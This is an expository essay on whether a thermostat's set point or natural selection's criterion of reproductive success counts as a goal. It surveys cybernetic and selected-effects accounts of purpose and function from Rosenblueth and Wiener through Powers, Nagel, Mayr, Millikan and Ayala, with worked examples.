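# Whether a selection criterion or a set point can count as a goal

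## Feedback loops, natural selection and what a goal has to be

A goal is an end state that explains what a system does. For example, being on the train explains why a commuter runs down the platform. Nobody disputes that most people have goals in this sense, but there is dispute over whether feedback control and natural selection involve them, since both produce orderly, purposeful-looking results without a planner. In feedback control, a device corrects departures from a reference value called the set point, as a thermostat does when a room drifts away from 20 °C. In natural selection, variants of an organism that leave more offspring displace those that leave fewer, and over many generations this produces eyes, wings and kidneys.

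Philosophers, biologists and control theorists disagree about whether a thermostat's set point of 20 °C is a goal. They also disagree about whether reproductive success, the criterion that determines which variants last, is a goal, and if so whose. Some accept the set point and reject the criterion, some trace all purpose back to selection, some accept both, and some think "goal" is a figure of speech in either case. The dispute also matters to machine learning researchers, who train neural networks against a numerical score and then have to ask what, if anything, the trained network pursues.

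### The heater

FBSwiki, the companion site to a control engineering textbook, defines feedback in its *Introduction* as the interaction of two or more systems that influence each other. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of *The Things We Do*, describes a household example, the flush toilet. A float on the water in the tank works a valve. After a flush, the water level drops and the float sinks, which opens the valve. The incoming water then lifts the float until the valve shuts. The owner can change the level to which the tank fills by sliding the float along its link. The mechanism is negative feedback because a low water level causes the level to rise. Positive feedback does the reverse and pushes a system to extremes, as when a microphone howls because it is too close to its own loudspeaker.

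Engineers have built feedback loops since the third century BC, when a water clock in Alexandria used one. In 1943, Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow made negative feedback the basis of a theory of purpose.

Most domestic thermostats run the heater at full power when the room is too cold and turn it off when the room is too warm, with a small gap between the two switching temperatures so that the heater does not switch on and off rapidly. The arithmetic is simpler for a heater whose power is proportional to the error, which is the set point minus the sensed temperature. The University of Exeter's *Types of Feedback Control* gives the equation as W = P × (Ts − To), where W is the heater's power, Ts is the set point, To is the temperature of the oven (here, the room) and P is a constant called the gain.

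A room settles at the temperature where the heat leaking out equals the heat coming in. The leak grows with the difference between indoors and outdoors, so the room ends up warmer than the street by an amount proportional to W. One number then governs the result. Call it the loop gain, g: the degrees of warming that the heater eventually delivers for each degree of error. At rest,

room − outside = g × (set point − room)

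and therefore

room = (outside + g × set point) / (1 + g).

With g = 9 and a set point of 20 °C, the room settles at (5 + 180)/10 = 18.5 °C when it is 5 °C outside. The error is 1.5 degrees, which produces 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 degrees of warming, and 5 + 13.5 = 18.5. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the room settles at 17.5 °C. A heater stuck at its old output would still supply 13.5 degrees of warming, leaving the room at 8.5 °C. With the feedback loop, a 10-degree drop outside lowers the room temperature by only 1 degree.

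A thermostat can keep a house near its set temperature without a thermometer outdoors. Haidekker (2014) remarks in *Design of a Comfortable Home HVAC Thermostat* that a furnace running for 8 minutes in every 30 might hold a house steady in some conditions. But the running time it needs depends on the temperature outside, so the thermostat senses the room temperature and adjusts the heating to match. An open window or a dozen guests would also trigger the right sort of correction, although the heater contains no information about windows or guests.

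The room also never reaches 20 °C, because the heater's power is proportional to the error and would fall to zero if the error did. The remaining error is always 1/(1 + g) of the gap between the set point and the outside temperature, the same factor that Dynamics and Control's *First-order system with proportional control* derives for the general case. Raising g to 99 would bring the room up to 19.85 °C on the 5 °C day, but high gain can make a system unstable. The University of Exeter's oven overshoots and oscillates as the gain goes up, and eventually becomes unstable. The usual way to remove the remaining error is to add a term that accumulates the error over time, so that the power keeps changing until the average error is zero. With a purely proportional heater, then, the room settles at a temperature different from the set point, and anyone who inferred the set point from where the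 room settled would get it wrong.

### The variant

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents who contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring who do so as well. While all three hold, the population changes. Lewontin deliberately didn't specify how inheritance works, since genes, cytoplasm or culture would all do. He also left out the struggle for scarce resources, because two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

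Fitness, for the purpose of a calculation, is the expected number of offspring. Suppose that a population of asexual organisms has a fitness of 1.0 and that a variant with a fitness of 1.1 makes up 1% of it. Barton (2016) recommends following the ratio of the two types instead of their frequencies, because with constant relative fitnesses the ratio changes by the same factor each generation. It starts at 1 to 99. Every generation multiplies it by 1.1. The variant reaches half the population when the ratio is 1 to 1, so the ratio has to grow 99-fold, and that takes

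t = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 generations.

The variant spreads slowly at first and still accounts for only about 9% of the population at generation 24. Forty-eight generations after the halfway mark, it accounts for 99%. (The same formula reproduces the worked example in the University of British Columbia's *One-Locus Selection Models*, where a variant with a 1% advantage needs 924 generations to go from 1% to 99%.) All this assumes constant fitnesses, no mutation or migration, and a population large enough for chance not to matter. In a small population, chance could eliminate the variant in the first few generations despite its advantage.

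Selection can occur even without organisms. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put the raw materials of RNA in a tube with a copying enzyme and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and under the right conditions some mutants replicated faster than the original and took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis, doubling every 2.0 minutes in its presence, while the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes.

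### What each mechanism compares

In the heated room there is one temperature, and the loop changes it. In the population no individual's fitness goes up by a hair. What changes is how many there are of each kind. Control compares one actual state with a reference and corrects it; selection compares many variants with each other and keeps some. ("Compares" is loose in the second case. No component of the population takes a reading of both types. They multiply at different rates and the proportions follow.)

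The heater's output shrinks along with its error and reaches zero when the room is at exactly 20 °C. The calculation about the variant contains nothing equivalent to that error, because 1.1 is not a target that organisms with a fitness of 1.0 fall short of. The composition of the population would stop changing if every organism had a fitness of 1.1, just as it would if every organism had 1.0, and it would start changing again as soon as an organism with 1.2 appeared.

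Feedback loops and selection also respond differently to disturbances. When the weather turns cold, the loop pushes the room back towards 20 °C. When a population's conditions change, different variants may do well, and selection does not restore the population to an earlier composition. Spiegelman's resistant RNA had an advantage only while the inhibitor was in the tube. Without the inhibitor, resistant and non-resistant RNA both doubled every minute, so selection favoured neither.

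Concluding from this that the heater has a goal and selection has none requires the further premise that a goal must be something like a reference value against which a system corrects itself. Many people reject that premise. They can point out that one mechanism is often nested inside the other. Human bodies hold their temperature by shivering, sweating and adjusting their metabolism, which is a clear case of feedback control, and the loop exists because ancestors with such loops out-reproduced those without them. Such an animal has both a set point, or something close to one, and a history of selection, which leaves open the question of which one determines what the animal is aiming at.

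### Goal and function

Part of the difficulty is that someone who asks "what is it for?" may be asking about a goal or a function. On the standard account, the selected-effects theory, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier copies of the trait. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what the antlers' goal is. Antlers do not do anything that could have an endpoint. Only activities, processes and behaviours, or the whole organisms that engage in them, are candidates for goals, whereas any trait may have a function. Human artefacts show a similar split between part and whole. Tugby suggests in *Teleology* that a thermostat is arguably a goal-directed system, and that the function of the bimetallic strip inside it is to gauge temperature.

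The goal of a behaviour is usually also its function. "The goal of the bird's dance is to attract mates" means nearly the same as "the function of the bird's dance is to attract mates". The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that goal and function can differ, using the example of freshwater plankton, which move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He wrote that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish with artificial lamps. Its function is to keep their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

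Okasha thinks that Wright had the biology wrong. Light is the main cue the plankton respond to, but the behaviour is unlikely to have evolved because it gave them a steady supply of oxygen. The leading explanation is that it keeps them away from predators. The philosophical point still holds, since avoiding predators is also different from tracking light. The two go together in a natural lake, but plankton that follow a lamp are responding to light whether or not the move takes them away from predators.

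Okasha objects to Wright's wider claim that a function might also be a later consequence of the goal. If a behaviour brings about a goal state, and the goal state aids survival, then reaching the goal state was itself advantageous, and a biologist could call that the function. Which link in a causal chain counts as the function is partly a matter of convention. So goal and function can be clearly separated when they are correlates, such as light and predators, but less clearly when one causes the other.

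Plankton are a useful example because both candidates for a goal are present in the same animal. The level of light is the closest thing it has to a set point. The behaviour served the selection criterion, reproductive success, by helping the animal escape predators.

### Teleonomy

Biologists were long nervous about describing organisms in terms of purposes. They would write that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore to lay them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* lists four reasons the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave for this discomfort. Talk of purposes seemed to invoke a special life force and to let a future outcome cause a present event; for both reasons it seemed incompatible with mechanism; and it attributed minds to things that have none. Other writers added that nobody could test such claims.

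Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could describe behaviour as end-directed, as it plainly appeared to be, without committing themselves to final causes or to a plan behind evolution. Later writers did not all define it his way. Mayr, for one, reserved it for systems that run on a coded program, with the genome in mind. The definitions share the idea that organisms appear purposeful and that evolution explains this without foresight or a plan.

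Anyone who adopts the word on these terms has already accepted part of an answer, because the original idea, as Okasha describes it, is that the products of evolution show goal-directed behaviour and the process of evolution does not. That may well be right, but it needs an argument about what goals are, and introducing a new word does not provide one.

### Four tests

Four tests for a goal recur in those arguments. Okasha relies on versions of the first three to argue against definitions based only on a system's behaviour, and his discussion of organisms with divided purposes suggests the fourth.

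1. The supposed goal has to explain the behaviour. A marble that rolls down the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, but gravity and the shape of the bowl account for the whole trip, and calling the bottom its goal adds nothing.
2. The system has to be able to miss it. A salmon may be making for the stream where it hatched even though the stream has dried up, so the goal cannot just be whatever state the behaviour ends in.
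3. It has to be one definite thing. A swallow that flies south reaches warmer air, finds more insects and improves its chances of living to breed, and its route alone does not show which of these is "the" goal.
4. It has to belong to the system itself. An ant carrying a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it, and that serves the fluke's life cycle at the ant's expense.

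A function can go unfulfilled, just as a goal can be missed, and medicine depends on this idea. Garson notes in *Function and Teleology* that a kidney with glomerulonephritis counts as malfunctioning, which presupposes that extracting waste from the blood is still its function when it does so badly.

Much of the disagreement arises because few people apply all four tests with equal strictness, so two philosophers could agree on every fact about the heater and the plankton and still disagree about which of them has a goal. The proportional heater misses its set point on every cold day, by 1.5 degrees when it is 5 °C outside, so someone who cares most about the possibility of failure will be inclined to grant it a goal. Someone who cares most about ownership will point out that the householder turned the dial. Reproductive success helps explain why plankton dive at all, which is a strong reason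 to count it as a goal if explanation matters most. But it is much harder to say whether that goal would belong to the animal, its genes, the population or nothing.

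## The view that a set point is a goal and a selection criterion is not

People who count the heater's set point as a goal, but not reproductive success, hold that a thing acts with a purpose when its own error steers what it does. The heater meets that condition, but a population under selection does not.

### The torpedo and the clock

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) made this claim in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* as part of a scheme for classifying behaviour. They considered only how an object and its surroundings affect each other, and deliberately ignored how the object works inside. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because it uses energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object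 reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. All other active behaviour is random. They further divided purposeful behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it along the way. This correction may or may not involve prediction. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source it is reacting to.

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the common opinion that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel specifically to behave without purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it isn't moving towards any final condition. A gun works the same way whether someone uses it to hit a target or fires it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because it turns when the target ship turns, and they wrote that its purpose is intrinsic to it.

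Rosenblueth and colleagues thought the same account covered people. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the end but not the muscle movements that achieve it. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. A machine that overcorrects as it tracks a moving light swings in the same way. Because of this likeness, they suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. So the theory at least did more than relabel torpedoes, since it gave physiologists something to investigate.

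They then defined teleology as purpose controlled by negative feedback, which removes the old worry about a future outcome causing a present event. The current gap between the torpedo's heading and the direction of the ship causes the torpedo to turn, and the torpedo can be as deterministic as any other machine.

In this definition, the goal is outside the system and signals have to come from it. That fits the torpedo, which picks up some trace of the ship, but it fits the thermostat badly, because a room at 18.5 °C contains no object at 20 °C that could send the heater a signal. The 20 °C is a setting on the device.

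"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" is also unclear about whether purpose needs feedback. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback, but it classifies a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any correction, as purposeful behaviour without feedback. It reconciles the two by requiring signals from the goal only "at some time", since the snake sees the frog before it strikes.

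### The empty mouse-hole and other objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) criticised the paper that had introduced these ideas, which Wiener's book *Cybernetics* had since made famous. He noticed that the paper defined behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, which would cover a static object with other things moving around it. He had a similar complaint about purpose. If any state that a thing reliably settles into is a goal, then a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind has the goal of returning to its lowest point, and nearly everything else has a goal too. He doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

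Another objection concerns missing targets. Tugby traces it to a second paper by Taylor from the same year and then to the philosopher Israel Scheffler. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog is trying to get out whether or not the door ever opens. Similarly, chemists who spend years looking for an element that does not exist still have a goal. But if a goal is an outside object whose signals guide the behaviour, their search has no goal, because there is no object to produce the signals.

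Allowing goals that are never reached creates another difficulty, because the behaviour no longer shows which goal it was. Tugby gives the example of his baby son, who must sometimes have cried at night while both parents slept. The crying doesn't show whether he wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If a theory defines goals by behaviour alone, there is also no further fact about which one he wanted.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in 1950, complaining that he had not explained what he took purpose to be. They conceded much of the charge that their definition was too broad, accepting a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass as purposeful and holding that purpose comes in degrees. Accepting the compass is hard to reconcile with the 1943 scheme, in which only active behaviour could be purposeful. A compass needle has no energy supply of its own, so its swing looks passive under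 that scheme.

Their argument about human purposes was stronger. "The Engineering of Purpose", a chapter of *The Things We Do*, opens with their example of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical senses and controls drove the car instead of a human. They also pointed out, as Tugby reports, that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. A complicated weapon might hunt down something its builders never meant it to hit, and keep doing so however the victim dodged. That answers at least part of the objection that the thermostat's goal is really the householder's.

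To find out what a system's goal is, they advised putting it in different situations and watching whether it adjusts so as to reach the supposed end. This suggests that the dog's goal is to get out because it *would* leave if someone opened the door. But suppose the dog puts its nose out, finds a hard frost, and decides to stay. It was still trying to get out a minute earlier. We could say that the dog would leave provided its goal had not changed, but that uses the word the theory was supposed to define. Saying that it would leave "in ideal conditions" is no better, because nobody can list those conditions without already knowing what the dog wants. Something must also make it true that the dog would leave, presumably something in the dog.

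Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor and Scheffler mainly criticized the "black box" method and the word "teleological", while both sides took the concept of feedback for granted. A defender of the view can therefore still appeal to feedback, but examine the system's internal mechanism instead of treating it as a black box.

### The reference signal

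The control theorist William Powers avoids the problem of the missing target by placing the goal inside the system. Powers (1995), in *The origins of purpose*, holds that a purpose "is simply a reference signal", an internal signal that fixes the value to which the system will bring some sensory input. In a thermostat, the reference is the dial setting. A homing torpedo might have a reference that amounts to "the noise is dead ahead". Its circuits contain that reference whether or not there is a ship in the sea, so on this view the torpedo has a goal even when it has no target.

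This solution conflicts with ordinary speech when a torpedo follows a decoy that makes exactly the right noise. We would ordinarily say that the torpedo has missed its goal, which was the ship. On Powers's account it has done what it was for, because a control system's purpose is to control an effect that the environment has on its sensors. To count the ship itself as the goal, we need something more than a reference signal.

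On Powers's account, very simple things can have goals. His example is an enzyme, modelled by the biochemists Hayashi and Sakamoto, that drives the production of a certain product. As the product builds up, it raises the level of a substance that switches the enzyme off. Another substance switches the enzyme on. The enzyme flips sharply between states when the two substances are near equal concentrations, so the product settles at a level that depends on the "on" substance, with which it has no direct chemical relationship. Draining some product away speeds up the reaction. In the simulation, the supply of raw material could vary tenfold without shifting the product's level. The "on" substance sets that level as a thermostat's dial sets the temperature. Powers is willing to say that such a system intends or desires, because he thinks these words fundamentally refer to a relationship between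 a system and its environment, not to thought.

Many philosophers are not satisfied with that. Frederick Adams had made a similar proposal in 1979, that the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature. Tugby sets out the usual objection, which is that real representation can be about things that do not exist, that this capacity is often regarded as the mark of a mind, and that a thermostat has nothing like a mind. Okasha is more hopeful. Cognitive scientists routinely attribute representations to unconscious subsystems of the brain, and a system can produce goal-directed behaviour by holding an inner state that represents the goal, comparing it with the actual state and changing the actual state to match. He thinks such a representation is the most promising candidate for what all goal-directed processes have in common, though he is unsure that it extends to cases such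 as a tadpole growing into a frog.

Powers also has something to offer on the question of whose goal it is. He describes hierarchies in which one control system acts by adjusting the reference signal of another. The householder who turns the dial fits this pattern, since she is keeping her own comfort near some level by changing what the heater aims at. She and the heater would each have a purpose, and hers would explain why the heater has the one it does. (How an outsider could discover the reference, by disturbing the system and seeing what it defends, is a separate problem.)

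### Blood, marbles and steam engines

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to explain goals without inner representations. His main example was the water in human blood, which the body keeps at about 90%. If the blood gains or loses water, the kidneys, muscles and skin adjust to compensate. Nagel used "plasticity" for the body's ability to reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes. He used "persistence" for its ability to keep to that end despite interference, because changes in one part make up for changes in another.

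Tugby gives the more exact version. Each part of a system is in some state, and the system as a whole is in some state G. Nagel used the term "primary variation" for a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed the same. The system is directed towards G if, over some range of primary variations, the other parts change so that it stays in G or returns to it. The wider the range, the more strongly goal-directed the system is. An observer can check all this without knowing how the mechanism works.

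Unfortunately a marble in a bowl seems to pass. Push it a small distance x away from the bottom and gravity pulls it back with a force of approximately

F = (w/R) × (0 − x)

where w is the marble's weight and R is the radius of the bowl's curve. This has the same form as the proportional heater's equation, a constant multiplied by the difference between a resting value and the actual one, and the marble comes back from any side and after any number of pushes. Almost nobody wants to say that it is trying to get to the bottom.

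Nagel excluded the marble with a third condition, orthogonality, which requires the states of the compensating parts to be independent of one another, so that no law of nature fixes one once the other is given. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the flow of steam. If someone disconnects the governor from the engine, any engine speed can go with any arm speed. Likewise, if someone cuts the wire from the heater's sensor, any room temperature can go with any output. The marble's displacement can't be disconnected from the force on it, because the displacement, the weight and the shape of the bowl together determine the force.

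Okasha calls this condition "somewhat obscure", and it does seem that Nagel devised it to exclude the marble. Powers has a better reason for excluding it, based on the source of the energy. When a finger pushes the marble up the side of the bowl, the only energy available to bring it back is the energy the finger supplied. A control system draws on its own energy supply, so a small disturbance can trigger a large response. Opening a window takes hardly any work, but the furnace may burn fuel for hours to counteract it. This criterion would also exclude the pendulum and the compass, so Rosenblueth and Wiener did not need to concede those cases.

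One could also count the marble as goal-directed. Nagel allowed that systems are goal-directed to different degrees, and Tugby asks why a marble should not be goal-directed to a very low degree. That would be consistent, but it drops the requirement that a goal explain something.

Nagel's theory has a more serious problem than the marble. Okasha judges that no version of it manages to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and allow for goals that are missed or do not exist. He adds that people are often not persistent. They take up a project and then drop it, yet everyone agrees that they had a goal while the project lasted. They seem to count as goal-directed because of the goal they had in mind, not the pattern of their behaviour.

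### Mayr's program

Ernst Mayr agreed that evolution has no goal, but he did not think feedback was the source of purpose. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) required any teleonomic process to have a program, which he described as coded information that controls the process and leads it towards its end. The program is material and exists before the process begins, so the goal does not act from the future. Feedback corrects a developing embryo, which constantly risks going off course, but Mayr thought that such corrections only help the process reach its end more precisely, and that the important thing is what starts the process.

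Mayr used "teleomatic" for processes that have an end point but no program, such as a river reaching the sea or a hot iron bar cooling to room temperature. Programs can be closed, with complete instructions in the DNA, or open, with gaps for experience to fill. A gosling, for example, inherits the tendency to follow a parent but learns from early experience what to follow. Because the program holds the end point, Mayr can handle the case of the salmon whose home stream has dried up much as Powers handles the missing ship.

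Mayr's work offers only awkward support for the view that a set point is a goal, though. He had once been willing to extend "teleonomic" to artefacts such as loaded dice, but by 1992 he considered human artefacts to be only analogues of teleonomic systems. It is hard to see why, since he wrote in the same article that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition and that biological programs are strictly equivalent to those of information theory. A heating controller with a stored schedule would therefore seem to qualify as teleonomic.

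Nagel objected that the knee-jerk reflex is programmed, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Mayr replied that some reflexes do serve an end, such as the blink when something approaches the eye, and that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant by-product, like the sound of the heart. Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes the program, so people must be judging goals by behaviour. Okasha answers that this confuses how we tell whether something has a goal with what it is to have one. He is right to separate the two, but Mayr himself admitted that biologists infer that the program exists from what the organism does. So when the behaviour is compatible with several goals, saying that the program determines the goal does not help anyone find out which goal it is.

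Okasha's own objection is more serious. Genes are crucial to all the processes Mayr had in mind, but whether a gene is active often depends on triggers from the environment. He considers the program at best a metaphor. He would keep the idea of looking inside the organism for a state that stands for the end point, which brings Mayr's view back quite close to Powers's.

### Why evolution fails the condition

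Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, combined the two halves of the view. He argued, against Taylor, that evolutionary theory revives teleology. In his account, negative feedback clarifies what purposiveness is, and evolution explains how feedback systems arose in nature, but evolution itself is neither a teleological process nor a negative feedback system. Falk also asked why people are dissatisfied with an evolutionary explanation of purpose, in which luck plays an unavoidable part.

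The argument is short: purpose requires negative feedback, natural selection is not negative feedback, and so natural selection has no purpose. Mayr supplies evidence for the second step, although he would not have accepted the first. Selection works on the individuals of one generation and, as he puts it, starts anew in the next. What it favours keeps changing, so that lineages zigzag, and many run into dead ends. Biologists decide only afterwards whether a change counted as an improvement. When they write that species evolved barriers to interbreeding "in order to" protect their genetic integrity, Mayr takes them to mean that individuals who avoided hybridising left more offspring. (Stabilising selection, which favours the middle of a range, looks more like correction and is harder for this argument to handle.)

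The example of the snake makes the first step less secure. If the snake's strike is purposeful even though it isn't corrected on the way, then a system without a feedback loop can still have a goal. A defender can fall back on the weaker requirement that some signal from the goal must reach the system at some time. The snake gets that signal when it looks at the frog, but it is difficult to find an equivalent in a population.

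Powers gives a minimal example of the difference: the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can only swim straight or tumble into a random new direction. It delays its next tumble when the concentration of an attractant is rising and tumbles sooner when the concentration is falling. This moves it towards the source at more than half the speed it could reach if it could steer. The tumbles are as random as mutations, but the bacterium senses whether the concentration is rising and changes course while it is still alive, whereas a population under selection alone adjusts only through the deaths of those that went the wrong way.

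Powers offers an account, which he admits is "based more on imagination than fact", of how blind selection could have produced the first system that senses and corrects. In his account, several kinds of molecule form and break up in an energy-rich soup. Their by-products alter the soup, and the state of the soup affects how accurately each kind is copied. If a kind's by-products increase a disturbance, its copies soon change beyond recognition or stop forming, whereas a kind whose by-products counteract the disturbance lasts longer and becomes more common. The effect is weak at first because there is no amplification. Later, kinds appear whose reactions involve catalysts, so that a small disturbance sets off a large correction, and these crowd out the rest. Finally, some of the systems acquire a bias and hold the soup at a level other than the one it would drift to by itself. The levels that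 allow better copying persist. Powers regards the bias as the first adjustable reference signal, but he thinks purpose existed before it, because a system without a reference signal behaves exactly like one whose reference is zero.

He describes the molecules' purpose as keeping the soup in a certain condition. "Faithful reproduction is not a goal of the system of molecules", he writes, because nothing tells them to reproduce faithfully. Copying failures led to changes, and the changes stopped when the molecules began to control whatever had been causing the failures.

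The chemistry is guesswork, but the distinction does not depend on it. It would also apply to a kidney, which regulates water and contains no reference value for offspring. Still, people who trace purpose to selection can use the story to support their view. The molecules hold the soup at one level and not another because populations that held it at other levels copied themselves badly and disappeared. Reproductive success therefore explains why the reference is set where it is, even if no molecule ever had reproduction as its purpose.

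## The view that purposes come from selection

For Powers, holding the soup at a certain level is his molecules' purpose simply because they defend that level. Many philosophers of biology think this is not enough. For them, a set point is a purpose only because of its origin, which in living things is selection.

### Why the heart is there

Larry Wright, who used the example of the plankton, proposed a formula that Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions*, finds striking for its simplicity. To say that the function of X is Z means that

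(a) X is there because it does Z, and
(b) Z is a result of X's being there.

Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, not because they thump, so pumping is the function and the thump is a by-product.

*Functional explanation*, a University of Hong Kong course page, calls clause (a) too weak to rule out mere effects. Suppose a pebble is wedged under a boulder in a stream, and the boulder's weight stops the current from carrying the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the boulder, and it props up the boulder as a result of being there. Both clauses hold, yet nobody thinks the pebble is there *in order to* prop up the boulder. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, draw the same distinction between existing because of an effect and existing in order to produce it. They think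 selection makes the difference, which is the central idea of the selected-effects theory.

Millikan defended her 1984 version of this view in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Roughly, an item has F as its "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists partly because they did. An item can also have F as a *derived* proper function if the function of whatever produced it was to bring about F by making something of that kind. She meant the full definition to cover tools, words and deliberate actions as well as organs.

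Millikan's analysis obviously resembles Wright's, but she denied that the two overlapped at all. She read "because it does Z" as ordinary history, meaning "because things like it did Z in the past". Wright had refused that reading, and she complained that he never explained how what a heart does now could cause it to be there now.

Neander (1991) likewise defended the selected-effects theory in *Functions as Selected Effects*, but she and Millikan disagreed about what kind of claim it was. William Harvey worked out what the heart does two centuries before Darwin, so critics concluded that selection could hardly be part of what "function" means. Millikan replied that she was not analysing the meaning of the word. Her definition was meant to resemble the discovery that water is H₂O, which is compatible with people having recognised water before they had heard of hydrogen. Neander thought conceptual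 analysis was worth defending, but she analysed the usage of modern biologists instead of ordinary speech, as Amundson and Lauder explain in *Function without purpose*.

### Failing at a function

The theory's main attraction is that it explains how something can fail to perform its function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, because it comes from a line of hearts that continued because they pumped. If a heart's function were only what it can do now, pumping would no longer be the diseased heart's function.

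Millikan argues that a diseased heart's purpose doesn't come from its resemblance to hearts that work. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a wholly new principle is still a can opener even if it never opens a can. What typical members of a kind do doesn't determine their purpose either, since most performances of a mating display may attract no mate.

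To say that the trapped dog "would leave in ideal conditions", we need to be able to list those conditions. Millikan discusses a similar problem with a mouse called Amos, who runs from cats, but not when he is under water or has just swallowed cyanide. She suggests that "normal conditions" are those in which mice's dispositions helped them survive in the past. They can't be the average conditions for mice, because those would change if someone threw all the other mice into outer space. They can't be the best conditions for Amos either, since those include a world without cats. Millikan's definition lets us list the conditions for fleeing from cats without first assuming what Amos wants. It is less clear that it would settle what a particular dog wanted on a particular occasion.

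### Body temperature and the dial

Ayala (1970) put forward a biologist's version in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, before Wright's 1973 article. He distinguished conscious purposes, self-regulating systems (such as mammalian body temperature and the thermostat) and structures such as the hand, which is fit for grasping but regulates nothing. All three meet a test of usefulness. A feature of an organism is there for an end if it contributes to survival or reproduction and if this contribution explains why the organism has it. A man-made device passes if someone designed it to serve a purpose. A pendulum at rest and a chemical buffer fail, although both tend to return to their earlier state.

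Human beings die if their temperature moves more than a few degrees from normal. According to Ayala, we have sweating, shivering and other mechanisms that prevent this because ancestors that had them reproduced more successfully. On this view, 37 °C is a standard that a body can meet or fail to meet, because selection favoured bodies that regulated their temperature to about that level. If the same body had settled at 37 °C for some unrelated reason, as a hot iron bar settles at room temperature, 37 °C would be only a fact about the body.

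A thermostat's setting of 20 °C is a standard because someone chose it. Ayala calls this "external" teleology, in contrast with the "internal" teleology of organisms, and traces it to conscious intention. Millikan argues that human intentions themselves have proper functions, which match what people intend, so the dial gets its function from the householder's intention.

Suppose a cat knocks the dial round to 27 °C while the householder is out. The heater now keeps the house at 27 °C as it used to keep it at 20 °C. On Powers's account, its purpose has changed because its reference signal has changed. On the selection view, the heater is overheating the house, because nobody chose 27 °C. Someone would need to know the new setting to predict the gas bill, and the old one to put the dial right. The two views seem to address different questions, so both can be true.

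### Does selection need a purpose of its own?

This view doesn't require natural selection to aim at anything. Selection could give hearts a purpose without having one itself, just as an election makes someone president without being president.

Ayala is often willing to use the word "goal". He writes that natural selection is teleological in two ways: it results in greater reproductive efficiency, which one may call its goal, and it produces organs and behaviours that have ends. But he also writes that it is "not at all teleological" in another sense, since it doesn't tend towards any particular kind of organism. Many lineages go extinct, and others adapt to the same conditions in different ways. In deserts, for example, cacti store water in their stems, other plants go without leaves until it rains, and others complete their lives in a few wet weeks and survive the rest of the year as seeds.

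The selected-effects theory needs only Ayala's claim that selection produces things with ends. Someone can accept it and still reject his description of reproductive efficiency as selection's goal. Nor does the theory make reproduction the immediate end of every organ. Ayala distinguishes the proximate end of a feature, such as regulating the salt in the blood, from the reproductive success to which such features ultimately contribute. (Which of a trait's several useful effects selection favoured it for is a further difficulty.)

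### Regulation as a kind of selection

González de Prado and Saborido argue that anyone who accepts the selected-effects theory should accept a second source of purposes, one that operates within a single lifetime. They understand selection as differential reinforcement, in which a process promotes, keeps or repeats things that have certain effects and inhibits things that don't. A gardener who keeps the flowers and pulls up the weeds is selecting in this sense, and so is an animal that learns by trial and error. Natural selection also qualifies, because variants reproduce at different rates.

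They then point out that regulation in an organism does the same thing to the organism's own activities. In *E. coli*, for example, the proteins that control tumbling prolong swims towards an attractant *because* they lead there, and this makes reaching the attractant the purpose of the swimming. Similarly, the pancreas responds to high blood sugar by releasing insulin, which causes muscle and fat to take up more glucose and the liver to release less from its stores.

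Regulatory purposes don't depend on ancestry, so they can conflict with purposes that come from natural selection. González de Prado and Saborido imagine bacteria whose receptors respond to a substance that was absent from the environment where they evolved and does them no good. The bacteria swim towards it anyway. Their regulatory purpose, unlike their evolutionary one, predicts where they will go, as it does with plankton following a lamp.

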